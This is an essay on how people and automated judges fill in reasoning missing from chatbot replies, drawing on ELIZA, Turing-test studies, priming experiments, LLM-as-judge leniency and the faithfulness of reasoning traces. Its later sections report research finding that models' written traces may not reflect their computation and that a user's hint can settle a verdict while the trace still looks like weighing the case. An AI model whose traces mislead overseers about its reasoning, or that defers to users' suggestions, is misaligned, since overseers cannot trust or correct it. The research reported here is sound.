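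Weizenbaum and Garfinkel were also partly answering different questions. Garfinkel wanted to know how users arrive at a meaning, and Eisenmann and colleagues stress that he took no position on whether ELIZA was intelligent. They compare this with a 1964 discussion among sociologists, in which Erving Goffman said that witches are obviously not real and that sociologists should correct people who believe in them. Garfinkel and Harvey Sacks replied that the sociologist's first job is to explain how people come to treat witches as real. A hospital choosing software to sort referral letters can't be so neutral, because it needs to know whether the software can really do the sorting. It can still use Garfinkel's method to find out how much of the apparent reasoning its doctors supply.

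### What to put in place of the replies

An evaluator who wants an empty partner for a chatbot study has at least four options, which keep different features of a real conversation:

| Replies | Fluent? | On the user's topic? | Responsive to the latest message? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, from conversations on any subject | Yes | No | No |
| Transplanted from another user with a similar problem | Yes | Yes | Only by luck |
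| Shuffled, the model's own replies to this user in the wrong order | Yes | Yes, including the user's details | Only by luck |
| Scripted, from a program such as ELIZA | Less so | Only by repeating the user's words | Yes, to keywords |

The bakery owner might, for example, receive replies that a chatbot wrote for the owner of a shoe shop. Suppose 70 of 100 shopkeepers say the chatbot found the cause of their problem when the replies are genuine, 45 when they are transplanted and 10 when they are random. In the shopkeepers' judgment, replies that fit their own case add 25 percentage points over replies that only fit the topic, which in turn add 35 over fluent text about something else.

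Shuffling is harder to arrange because the replies have to exist before they can be reordered. The user could write all the questions in advance and have the model answer them, and the evaluator could then present each question with the answer to a different one. But if one of the answers names the school closure, the bakery owner can find it wherever it appears. Shuffled replies are therefore empty only when their content depends on the question, as a yes or no does. With longer replies, shuffling tests whether it matters that each answer follows its own question.

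A script like ELIZA's reuses the user's words without adding any knowledge, so it isolates the effect of seeming to listen. However, its stilted style may itself lead users to give it less credit. An evaluator could instead instruct a language model to restate each message fluently and ask a follow-up question, without adding information. Such a model might still give some advice, so the evaluator should check whether its replies alone would help someone else solve the problem.

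A study may also need a condition with no replies at all, because describing a problem can be enough to help a person solve it. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) compared a chatbot for people recovering from a breakup with a survey that involved no chatbot. Of the 94 people in the chatbot group who answered the follow-up questions, 61.7 per cent reported a sudden insight during the session, compared with 19.3 per cent of the 109 in the survey group. The survey group's rate was almost a third of the chatbot group's, so crediting the chatbot with every insight in its group would overstate its effect. The 42-point difference combines the effect of what the chatbot wrote with the effect of having a conversation. Adding a group with transplanted replies would help separate the two.

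Users can report an insight that is wrong, and their satisfaction is even weaker evidence of a correct answer. The physics student thought he had received clear advice to leave university. In the shopkeeper example, an accountant might confirm the cause in only 30 of the 45 cases where the owner credited the transplanted replies. Those 30 owners would have found the cause themselves but credited the chatbot, and the other 15 would have settled on a wrong cause. Evaluators should therefore score the result against an independent standard as well as asking users what they thought.

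Ratings can also be high for reasons unrelated to the replies. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) describes a pilot study of chatbots that coach people to exercise. Median ratings for how natural the replies sounded were between 4 and 4.5 out of 5 in all three conditions, and some participants described the deliberately unempathetic chatbot as sympathetic. The paper suggests that participants may have rated every version highly to please the experimenter. If that happens in a study with an empty partner, the empty partner's score will be too high, and the genuine replies will seem to add less than they do.

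### ELIZA's score in Turing tests

Weizenbaum called ELIZA a "striking form of Turing's test" in 1966, according to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025). Researchers now include ELIZA in such tests to check the judges. If judges can't tell even ELIZA from a person, their failure to detect a language model means little. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), ELIZA did better than GPT-3.5 and several differently prompted versions of GPT-4. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), participants talked with one partner at a time for five minutes. They judged ELIZA to be human 22 per cent of the time, GPT-4 54 per cent and real people 67 per cent.

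In the three-party test that Jones and Bergen published in 2026, where judges chose between a person and a machine, some models received only brief instructions to pass as human, along with background information. Others also received a persona, a shy young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, gives the results of a later version in which conversations lasted 15 minutes. The table shows how often, in per cent, judges chose the machine as the human:

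| Machine | 5 minutes, students | 5 minutes, Prolific | 15 minutes, Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69 | 76 | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | 59 |
| Llama-3.1-405B, persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| Llama-3.1-405B, no persona | 26 | 47 | – |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28 | 42 | – |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17 | 25 | – |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 17 |

ELIZA scored 23 per cent overall in the five-minute tests, which gives a measured floor for the language models. GPT-4.5 with the persona scored 73 per cent, 50 points above the floor. GPT-4o scored 21 per cent, slightly below it. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not score significantly higher than ELIZA in either group of judges. Across both groups, though, GPT-4.5 won 50 of 141 games and ELIZA won 31 of 133. A simple test on those totals suggests that chance would produce a difference this large only about 3 per cent of the time, so GPT-4.5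 was probably somewhat above the floor even without the persona.

The floor measures more than semantic completion. A judge who guesses will choose the machine half the time, so if every wrong choice came from guessing, ELIZA's 23 per cent would mean that judges guessed in 46 per cent of games. Some judges may instead have chosen ELIZA because it seemed ignorant, since one reason they gave for a verdict was that a witness didn't know something "any AI should know". Subtracting ELIZA's score removes the effect of guessing only if judges guess as often with the other machines, and they probably guess more often when a machine is more convincing.

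Longer conversations seem to have helped judges recognise ELIZA. Among Prolific participants, its score fell from 27 per cent in the five-minute tests to 17 per cent in the 15-minute version. Within the five-minute tests, however, Jones and Bergen found that judges were less accurate about ELIZA in longer games. One explanation is that judges who quickly recognised ELIZA ended the game early, which they could not do in the 15-minute version.

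These scores also measure how human a machine seems, which is different from how well it reasons. GPT-4o scored about the same as ELIZA here, but it solved most of the college mathematics questions in ChatBench, which ELIZA could not have attempted. Judges tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of the five-minute games and mostly made small talk. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) reuses the transcripts with automated judges that took no part in the conversations.

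The judges also knew that one of their two partners was a machine, and they had to identify it. Garfinkel's students believed that the counsellor was trying to help them, and most people who consult a chatbot for advice are closer to the students than to the judges. ELIZA's 23 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how much reasoning a cooperative user would supply. To measure that, researchers would need to give empty replies to people who want help with a problem.

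### Specific replies and suspicious users

A yes or no leaves the user much more to fill in than a typical chatbot reply does, because either word fits almost any question Garfinkel's students could ask. If a transplanted reply contains four specific details, and each independently has an even chance of fitting the new user, all four will fit in only one case in 16. A shopkeeper whose chatbot keeps mentioning a delivery van she doesn't own will soon realise that something is wrong, as Amanda Guinzburg did when ChatGPT quoted lines she had never written.

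Random yes-or-no answers therefore probably overstate how much people supply when they read detailed replies. Transplanted replies may understate it, because their wrong details stop people from filling in reasoning that they would have filled in with vaguer text. Evaluators can bring the two estimates closer together by matching the empty replies to the genuine ones in length and number of specific claims, and by transplanting replies only between users in very similar situations.

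Garfinkel found that students who suspected a trick temporarily became unwilling to continue. They then interpreted the answers as evidence of the deception, and found it very hard to accept that the answers were random. Their suspicions faded if the next answers made sense, especially if they agreed with what the students already thought. Users may therefore take longest to detect empty replies when the replies happen to confirm their opinions.

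Suppose 40 of the 100 shopkeepers with transplanted replies notice the mismatch and give the chatbot no credit, while 45 of the other 60 say it found the cause. The score is 45 per cent for the whole group and 75 per cent for those who noticed nothing. Excluding the 40 exaggerates the effect, because it leaves the users most inclined to complete what they read. Including them treats a badly disguised control as evidence that people don't complete replies. It is best to report both figures, and to ask users at the end of the session whether anything seemed wrong and when they first noticed it.

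Even if users can't tell that the replies are empty, the control measures what they can supply when they have to, and they have less to supply when the replies are good. Suppose shopkeepers credit an empty partner with a diagnosis in 45 cases and the real model in 70. They didn't necessarily supply the diagnosis in 45 of those 70, because the real model may have given a complete diagnosis in most of them and left little to add.

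The method also requires deceiving people, at least during the conversation. Garfinkel's students, some of whom had asked for advice about marriage or a career, were "intensely chagrined" when they learned the truth. Evaluators can reduce the harm by choosing low-stakes problems, such as planning a menu or diagnosing an invented company, and by explaining the control before the user acts on any advice. But people know less about an invented company than about their own lives, so they will have less knowledge to fill gaps in the replies and will probably give the empty partner less credit than they would for advice about a real problem.

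## Having outsiders judge the replies

To measure how much people supplied in a past conversation with a real model, an evaluator keeps the replies as they are and has outsiders score them instead of the people who took part. Tests with an empty partner can't measure what people supplied in a conversation that has already happened.

The person who held the conversation is a poor judge of the replies. Suppose a gardener's tomato plants have yellow leaves. She tells a chatbot that she waters them every evening, and it replies, "The watering is the most likely cause, so I'd change that first." She hasn't mentioned that the pots are standing in water, but she has seen it, so she reads the reply as a warning that she waters too much, which is true. A neighbour whose pots are dry by noon could read the same sentence as advice to water more. The gardener will find it hard to ignore what she knows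 about the pots, since she may not realise that she used it. She may also be reluctant to conclude that she wasted half an hour on the conversation, and if a friend recommended the chatbot, she expected good advice from the start.

### Four scorers for one transcript

To separate these influences, the evaluator collects four verdicts per transcript on whether the chatbot found the cause. The gardener gives the first, before she learns the right answer. A displaced reader gives the second after reading the whole transcript, and another reader gives the third after seeing only the chatbot's turns. The fourth comes from a strict key, which the evaluator writes before seeing any transcripts. The key gives credit only if the reply states that the plants are getting too much water.

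| Scorer | Evidence | Verdict on the gardener's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | The transcript, and the water under the pots | Correct |
| Displaced reader | The transcript | Probably correct, since every evening sounds like a lot |
| Reader of the model's turns | The reply | Impossible to tell |
| Strict key | What the reply states | No credit |

Suppose that in 100 such conversations the participants credit the chatbot with the diagnosis 80 times, the displaced readers 65 times and the readers of the model's turns 40 times, and that it gets credit 30 times under the strict key. The 50-point difference between the participants' score and the key's estimates semantic completion, and the scores in between help show where it comes from. Fifteen points come from what the participants knew but didn't type, and from their effort and expectations. Another 25 come from what the displaced readers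 found in the user's messages, and the last 10 from readers giving vague wording the benefit of the doubt.

This estimate can be too high, because ordinary conversation leaves a lot out. If the gardener asks whether she is watering too much or too little and the chatbot replies "Too much", the reply is incomplete without her question, but she hasn't added anything to the diagnosis. The evaluator should apply the key to each reply together with the question it answers, and the key should accept other wordings, such as "the roots are sitting in water". People can check the replies that the key rejects, as long as the evaluator separately reports any they accept. In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of what models know about early reading, a language model looks for the chosen letter in a multiple-choice reply when a program can't find it, and the results record which method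 produced each verdict.

Scoring keys can be very strict. *MP-Bench* (2026), which tests voice assistants in group conversations, told annotators to accept a response only if it explicitly stated both the model's own claim and which speaker the model agreed with. "I'm with her on this" would presumably fail, even if everyone knew what it meant.

Expert readers can disagree about how much a single omission matters. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes an answer to a Thai bar exam question that reached the right conclusion without naming the legal provision that decided the case. One examiner gave it 1 point because the provision was missing. Another gave it 7, noting that the provision was "implicit but not named", and a third gave it 8. None of them had talked with the candidate, so being an outsider does not by itself make a reader strict.

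Judgements of conversations vary too. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) asked two outsiders to read each of 175 pairs of dialogues and choose the system that the user would have found more satisfying. In 22 per cent of ratings, they answered that the two were about the same. When both readers chose a winner, they agreed only 65.1 per cent of the time. An evaluator therefore needs several readers per transcript and should publish the spread of their verdicts as well as the average. It also helps to ask a precise question and to use a form like the one in *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), where judges marked anonymous mathematical proofs correct or incorrect and justified each verdict in writing. They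 could also mark a verdict as uncertain, and did so for fewer than 3 per cent of proofs.

Displaced readers also miss things that are there. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions that writers reported in their own posts with the labels that outsiders gave the same posts. Agreement ranged from 0 to 0.45 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The participant may be the only person who knows whether a chatbot understood how they felt. The four-scorer comparison works best for questions like the gardener's, where an expert could inspect the plants.

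### Asking the model to commit itself

The gardener could have removed the ambiguity by asking, "Are the plants getting too much water or too little?" An evaluator can still ask this later by restoring the conversation up to and including the vague reply, adding the question and generating 50 answers. If 48 of them are "too much", the model reliably gives the right diagnosis from what the gardener typed. If only 26 are, the model does about as well as chance, and the gardener supplied the diagnosis by choosing how to read the vague reply.

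With two options, guessing alone would produce about 25 right answers. If the model has the answer in a fraction k of attempts and guesses in the rest, the fraction it gets right is p = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2p − 1. For 48 right answers, k is 0.92, and for 26 it is 0.04. An open question, such as how often she should water the plants from now on, is harder to answer correctly by guessing.

The wording must not favour either answer. "You mean I'm watering too much?" would supply the inference, as the bakery owner's question about the school did. As with "are you sure?", the evaluator should ask for a commitment after every conversation, even when the reply was already clear.

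A commitment shows what the model can answer when asked, which may be more than its earlier reply contained. Suppose 30 of the 100 original replies earn credit under the strict key. If the model then commits to the right cause in 85 conversations, it could usually make the diagnosis but expressed it badly. Participants who credited it with the diagnosis were mostly right about its ability, although they had to complete its replies. If it commits to the right cause in only 52, about what guessing would produce, the participants credited it with an ability it did not have.

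It's simpler to build the commitment into the task by asking the model, at the end of every conversation, to state the cause and one thing to change. The request should come last because the models that Laban and colleagues tested tended to propose solutions too early and then rely on them. If the model still doesn't choose, the evaluator should record that as a separate outcome and not let a scorer guess. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) tested automated graders on replies that contained an analysis, which might mention the right answer several times, but no final answer. The standard grader credited 11.5 per cent of these replies, and 15.1 per cent without the component that checked answers by fixed rules.

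### When taking part exposes the model

The gardener's knowledge made her a more generous judge than an outsider, but a participant can also be stricter. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) used 500 transcripts from Jones and Bergen's 2023 Turing test, in which interrogators questioned one witness at a time and decided whether it was human. Half the transcripts had human witnesses and half had machines. Rathi and colleagues had 109 students each read 50 of the transcripts and make the same decision, a setup they call a *displaced Turing test*.

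The live interrogators had been right in 64.8 per cent of these conversations, and the students were right in 48.6 per cent, slightly worse than guessing. The paper later gives the students' accuracy as 58.2 per cent, but that is the share of human witnesses they judged to be human. The paper's summary describes accuracy as below chance, which fits the lower figure.

Most of the difference came from the language models. The students correctly identified ELIZA, the usual low baseline in such tests, as a machine 85 per cent of the time. They took the most convincing version of GPT-4 for a human 78 per cent of the time, more often than they did the real humans. Live interrogators had taken that version for a human in 50.9 per cent of the same conversations, which Rathi and colleagues had chosen so that the live verdicts on it would split about evenly.

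Interrogators could follow up a suspicious answer and notice how long a reply took, which may explain their advantage. But the groups also differed in other ways. The interrogators came through social media, while the students took part for course credit and had 50 transcripts to judge. Interrogators could also end a conversation once they felt sure, which may be why students did better on shorter transcripts. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the 16-point gap came from taking part. It also tested how human a 2023 model seemed, not how well it reasoned.

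The participant's score minus the displaced reader's can be negative. For the most convincing version of GPT-4, the difference was about −27 points. In a study of reasoning, users who set trick questions could pull the average difference down while users who want help push it up, and the two effects could cancel out. The evaluator should therefore record what each user was trying to do and report the groups separately.

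### What people expect before they start

Expectations are easier to study than private knowledge, because an experimenter can create them. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 participants one of six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. Participants first saw a page describing a model from the same family, with its name, release year and capability scores. The description was accurate for a third of them. Another third read about a stronger model than the one they would use (the *oversold* group), and the rest read about a weaker one (the *undersold* group). They all then worked with their assigned model to recreate a picture, write a message applying for a sales job and turn sets of letters into funny acronyms.

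Before they began, the oversold group rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 on a seven-point scale and the undersold group at 4.79, a difference of 0.66 standard deviations. On a five-point scale for usefulness and ease of use, the averages were 4.21 and 3.96. After the three tasks, the oversold group still gave higher ratings, though by a smaller margin, even though two-thirds of them had used the weakest model in its family and two-thirds of the undersold group had used the strongest. The groups were split this way because nobody can oversell the strongest model or undersell the weakest.

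The quality of the finished work depended on which model participants actually used (a standardised effect of 0.44, p = 0.0006). The description had no detectable effect on it (0.14, p = 0.276). Quality did not predict how participants' ratings changed, with coefficients of −0.01 for usefulness and 0.11 for intelligence. Whether the model had met their expectations (0.47 and 0.50) and how much their confidence in working with it had grown (0.47 and 0.36) were much better predictors.

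The evidence here that expectations matter is stronger than the evidence that quality doesn't. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated with those of human raters at only 0.301, about the same as the raters' agreement with one another (0.298). Scores this noisy could easily hide a modest link between the quality of the work and the change in ratings.

An earlier experiment changed what people believed about a chatbot's motives. Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, had 310 people try a mental health companion and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. The researchers told some participants that it had no motives, some that it cared about them and some that it was manipulative. The companion was GPT-3 for 160 participants and ELIZA for the other 150. Average ratings on seven-point scales were:

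| Companion and question | Told it was caring | Told it had no motives | Told it was manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, trustworthy | 5.13 | 4.59 | 3.81 |
| GPT-3, effective in giving advice | 4.52 | 3.65 | 3.58 |
| ELIZA, trustworthy | 1.83 | 1.88 | 2.02 |
| ELIZA, effective in giving advice | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.09 |

Both differences for GPT-3 were statistically significant, and neither was for ELIZA. This may mean that a description works only if the replies are good enough to support it, though ELIZA's ratings were already so near the bottom of the scale that a warning could hardly have lowered them. Even for GPT-3, the descriptions didn't significantly change how helpful people found it overall.

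According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88 per cent of the participants who were told the companion was caring believed it, but only 44 per cent of those warned that it was manipulative did. The differences in ratings are much larger when participants are grouped by what they came to believe rather than by what they were told. Those who thought GPT-3 was caring gave it 5.17 for trustworthiness, while those who thought it was manipulative gave it 2.38. But participants weren't randomly assigned to these beliefs, so a bad conversation could have caused both the suspicion and the low rating.

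In both experiments, expectations changed the conversations as well as the ratings. Participants who believed GPT-3 was caring wrote to it more warmly, and its replies became warmer too. On the acronym task, Morabito and colleagues' oversold group sent more and shorter messages than the undersold group. Part of the difference in ratings may therefore come from how participants steered the model. An evaluator can isolate the effect of expectations on judgement by showing outside readers identical transcripts with different descriptions of the model. For every other purpose, readers shouldn't know which model wrote the replies.

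A description has less influence when there is little to interpret. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) told people that a computer mouse had AI support. They expected to do better with it, but their performance and their later ratings of the mouse didn't improve. Whether an acronym is funny is largely a matter of opinion, unlike whether a click hits its target, and Morabito and colleagues found their largest effects on the acronym task. But everyone did that task last, so the effects may instead have grown with time.

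### A language model as the judge

Many evaluators now use a language model to score replies. The model lacks the gardener's knowledge of the pots and hasn't put in the gardener's half-hour, so it can't fill gaps in a reply from private knowledge or effort. It can still fill them from general knowledge, and it may score fluent writing as if it were sound reasoning.

Rathi and colleagues also gave their transcripts to GPT-4, which was right 36.4 per cent of the time, worse than the students. It judged the real humans to be human in 34.8 per cent of cases, and the most convincing version of GPT-4 to be human in 70.9 per cent. GPT-3.5 agreed with GPT-4's verdicts 69 per cent of the time, but each model agreed with the live interrogators only 44 per cent of the time. Using GPT-3.5 to check GPT-4 would therefore have appeared to confirm many of GPT-4's mistakes.

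More recent judges have the most trouble with arguments that look finished but aren't. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared seven model judges with 48 expert mathematicians on more than 1,300 model-written proofs for 272 university-level problems. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.5 gave scores up to 0.18 too high on average, and Llama 4 Maverick up to 0.36. Llama passed 90.2 per cent of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7 per cent. The judges inflated scores even though they had detailed marking schemes that the experts had refined.

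In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) found that errors of this kind were concentrated among weak answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro separated nearly complete proofs from the rest quite well, but it overscored poor and partial ones and tended to credit incomplete outlines. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a judge without a reference solution or marking scheme overscored proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points by an average of 1.7 points. Of the 20 largest disagreements with human graders, 80 per cent involved polished proofs with fundamental logical errors. This is close to semantic completion, because the judge credits an argument with steps it lacks.

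Giving a model judge a reference answer prevents some errors but introduces others. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found that model judges credited fewer wrong answers when they had the correct solution, but the number of correct answers they rejected rose from 9 to 12. Some of the rejected answers were equivalent to the reference but written in a different form. When given a false solution instead, all five judges rejected correct answers, so a mistake in the reference can lead to mistakes in the judging.

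With a good key and a narrow question, a model can be stricter than people. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model judge compared answers to legal questions with official answers. In 0.9 per cent of cases it accepted an answer that the human raters had rejected, and in 10.8 per cent it rejected one that they had accepted, sometimes because the answer was consistent with the facts but not specific enough. A judge using a strict key should reject the gardener's reply for the same reason. For short factual questions, the carefully worded instructions in *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) produced verdicts that matched human ones 98 to 100 per cent of the time.

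A judge with an answer key can still be lenient when it has to weigh a long argument. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis for a Polish professional exam, but it scored every paper above the examining committee's mark and barely distinguished strong papers from weak ones.

Long replies are a less consistent problem. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists a preference for longer answers among the known biases of model judges, along with favoring whichever answer comes first and models from the judge's own family. But when six judges used a detailed marking scheme in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025), most scored long-winded answers slightly lower than concise ones.

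Using several judges reduces the effect of any one judge's quirks. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* takes the majority verdict of three models from different companies on short answers, and first removes each model's written-out reasoning so that it can't overshadow the answer. But averaging cannot remove an error that the judges share, as *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out. If all three judges misread "change the watering" as "water less", the majority verdict will repeat the mistake.

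Before trusting a judge, human or automated, an evaluator can test for this by mixing in replies that state no answer. Suppose 100 added replies mention watering without indicating whether the plants get too much or too little. A judge applying the strict key should credit none of them. If it credits 20, it is supplying the missing answer much as the gardener did, and its score for the real transcripts is probably too high as well.

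## Testing beliefs about the model's reasoning and intentions

Suppose a gardener tells a chatbot about her plants' yellow leaves and her evening watering, and it correctly diagnoses overwatering. A strict answer key can confirm the diagnosis, but not how the model reached it. She believes it connected the leaves with the watering, but it may blame overwatering whenever anybody mentions yellow leaves, which would often be right. Changing the question can help distinguish these explanations. If she writes that she waters once a fortnight and the pots are dry by noon, a model that used the watering should change its diagnosis, while one that goes by the leaves will repeat it. An evaluator can test other beliefs about a model in the same way, by writing down what each belief predicts, changing what should matter if the belief is true, and generating enough replies to see whether the prediction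 holds.

### Which sentence mattered

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called the *reasoning trace*. Such tests would be unnecessary if readers could learn from the trace how the model reached its answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in a trace influenced a later one.

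They defined influence by deletion. Let q be the question, M the model, and s₁, s₂ and so on the sentences of its trace. To find out whether sentence i influenced a later sentence t, they deleted sᵢ, kept everything else before sₜ, and had the model write the next sentence again:

s′ₜ = M(q, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ₊₁, …, sₜ₋₁)

If s′ₜ differs substantially in meaning from sₜ, then sₜ causally depends on sᵢ. The model always took the most likely next token (temperature 0) and ran on the same hardware each time, so only the deletion could have changed the sentence.

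Suppose a model is asked how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints on each of three days. It writes, "He does three sprints a day. That makes nine sprints a week. Each is 60 metres. So he runs 540 metres." To test the second sentence, we delete it and let the model continue from the first and third. If the model now writes that James runs 180 metres a day, the second sentence was crucial to the last one. If it still answers 540 metres, the second sentence had no influence by this definition, even though most readers would say the model used it to get the answer.

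Levy and colleagues used traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for 15 GSM8K problems. They chose school mathematics so that participants could concentrate on the connections between sentences. Each of 80 participants answered 50 questions. Each question highlighted a target sentence and offered four earlier sentences, exactly one of which was crucial to it. As a hint, participants also saw how the target would have begun without the crucial sentence.

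Participants chose the right sentence 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The best participant got 48 per cent. Scientific or technical background, experience with reasoning traces and time spent on a question made no significant difference. The average was 37.8 per cent on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9 per cent on Qwen's. The Qwen result was below chance, so people's intuitions were leading them away from the right sentence.

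Agreement among participants did not guarantee a correct answer either. On 25 of the questions, at least half of them chose the same sentence, and that sentence was correct 40 per cent of the time. The paper's abstract gives 42 per cent, but no whole number of correct answers out of 25 produces that figure, so 40 is more likely to be right.

### What deletion can miss

Some of the participants' mistakes look reasonable. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The target sentence gave Charleston's total as 4 multiplied by 20. Most participants chose the earlier statement that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. But the trace repeated that fact immediately before the target, so the model could do without the first mention, and the crucial sentence was "Seattle has 20 sheep."

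Deleting one sentence at a time misses *redundancy*. When either of two sentences would be enough, removing only one changes nothing, so neither seems to matter. Similarly, neither the user nor the model gets any credit for a puzzle that each could have solved alone. An evaluator can catch redundancy by also deleting both sentences together.

Deleting a sentence can also exaggerate its influence. In a problem about a file download, the crucial sentence was "First, let me break down the problem into parts." Without it, the model began its next sentence with "Let me break it down step by step." This replaced the deleted sentence and may only have postponed the original target. In a problem about the price of glasses, deleting "Okay, let's see." from the beginning stopped the model from questioning its result 17 sentences later.

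No reader could have predicted that last effect from the meaning of the words. At temperature 0, a trivial change can determine which of two almost equally likely continuations the model produces. The test doesn't distinguish a deletion that lowers the chance of a sentence from 51 per cent to 49 from one that lowers it from 90 to 10. Generating many continuations at a higher temperature would show the difference.

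The experiment shows that people are bad at identifying which sentences in a reasoning trace would change a later sentence if deleted. That is a good reason to distrust a reader's account of how a trace works, but it doesn't show that the model did no reasoning. The experiment also included no traces written by people, so it doesn't show whether readers understand human reasoning any better. A rough equivalent for people would be to ask someone to continue from an edited version of their own written reasoning, though they would have to forget the original.

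### How much a step changes the answer

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured influence on the final answer and did not delete anything. They stopped a trace just before a step, had the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. Then they did the same just after the step. If V is the probability of that answer before the step and Q the probability after it, the step's *advantage* is

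A = Q − V

In a model's reasoning trace for a competition geometry problem, two steps look almost the same. One is a check for a mistake the model may have made in the problem setup, and the other is a check for a mistake it may have made in the coordinates of a point. The first step had no effect on the probability of the final answer, while the second, which uncovered a sign error, raised it from about 52 per cent to 94 per cent.

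Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they were at least 95 per cent confident that it changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. Fewer than 2 per cent of the steps a small model wrote for their main set of test problems met this standard. They then asked other language models to judge from the text alone which steps were consequential. Because the measurements are noisy, even a perfect judge could not get a perfect score, but the best untrained judge scored only a ninth of the attainable maximum.

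Extra training helped the judges mostly with traces that ended in a wrong answer. They reached about half of the maximum on those traces, but only 10 to 20 per cent on traces that ended in a correct answer. A reader who points to the moment when a model "saw" the solution is making the kind of judgement these judges were worst at.

A step can have zero advantage and still be necessary. A strong model will get 540 metres for James from any point in its trace, so no step raises the probability of a correct answer. Even the multiplication doesn't, because the model would have written an equivalent step anyway. Du and colleagues accept this consequence of their definition, but it also affects one of their broader conclusions. When they switched on a small model's longer reasoning mode, the share of responses that were likely to end correctly from the first step onwards rose from 24 to 61 per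 cent. They conclude that more problems were effectively solved before the response began. But the continuations they counted included written reasoning, so the rise shows that the model reached the answer more reliably, not that it could have done so without writing anything.

The same method shows how a user's hint can make reasoning unnecessary. Du and colleagues gave a model 100 anecdotes whose narrators most readers had judged to be in the wrong. When the prompt suggested that the narrator was not in the wrong, the model reached that verdict in 95 per cent of cases, compared with 37 per cent without the suggestion. The share of traces with at least one consequential step fell from 58 to 15 per cent. The user's suggestion had largely settled the verdict beforehand, even though the traces still look like the model weighing up the case.

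### Meaningless traces and necessary ones

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes how Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct reasoning traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones. The model's performance on a formal reasoning task did not get worse. Researchers at New York University found in 2024 that rows of dots could work in place of a readable trace. A team from Northeastern University and Berkeley reported in 2025 that 30 to 60 per cent of the steps in several open models' traces had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions.

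Dots contain no argument, but a model performs another round of computation for every token it writes, so a row of them gives it more processing before it has to answer. The result is therefore consistent with a model that works out the answer without putting the steps into words. It is also consistent with Kambhampati's hypothesis that traces make the model more likely to retrieve something useful from its training, much as mumbling can jog a person's memory. On either account, checking the written sentences does not check the process that produced the answer.

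These experiments show that readable text is sometimes unnecessary, but not whether it is unnecessary on harder problems. Du and colleagues found that the proportion of traces with a consequential step depended heavily on difficulty. It was comparatively low on GSM8K, but on AIME, a demanding American mathematics competition, almost every trace had at least one. Du and colleagues also cite research which found that traces tend to be faithful when a model needs them to perform well. Levy and colleagues used easy problems for the participants' sake, so they may have tested the model under the conditions where it needs the text least.

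Researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine acknowledged that negative results, especially from small open models, may not carry over to the latest commercial ones. Outsiders can't easily check, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw traces of their reasoning models. When an OpenAI model solved a famous geometry problem in May 2026, the company released a summary of the model's reasoning that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model, so some of the summary's clarity comes from the editing.

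Readers may also fill in missing steps when they read a reasoning trace. In *C2-Faith* (2026), researchers deleted intermediate steps from verified chains of reasoning, and model judges consistently overestimated how complete the remainder was. This is another case of semantic completion, with the missing material being an argument instead of an answer.

### Predicting the model's next answer

An explanation can be useful without describing the model's computation if it helps a reader predict what the model will do in slightly different cases. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) calls this *counterfactual simulatability*. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) illustrates it with a model that says dolphins swim because all aquatic animals swim. A reader will infer that the model would also say starfish swim. If the model says they don't, its explanation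 has misled the reader about the model, even though its answer about dolphins was correct.

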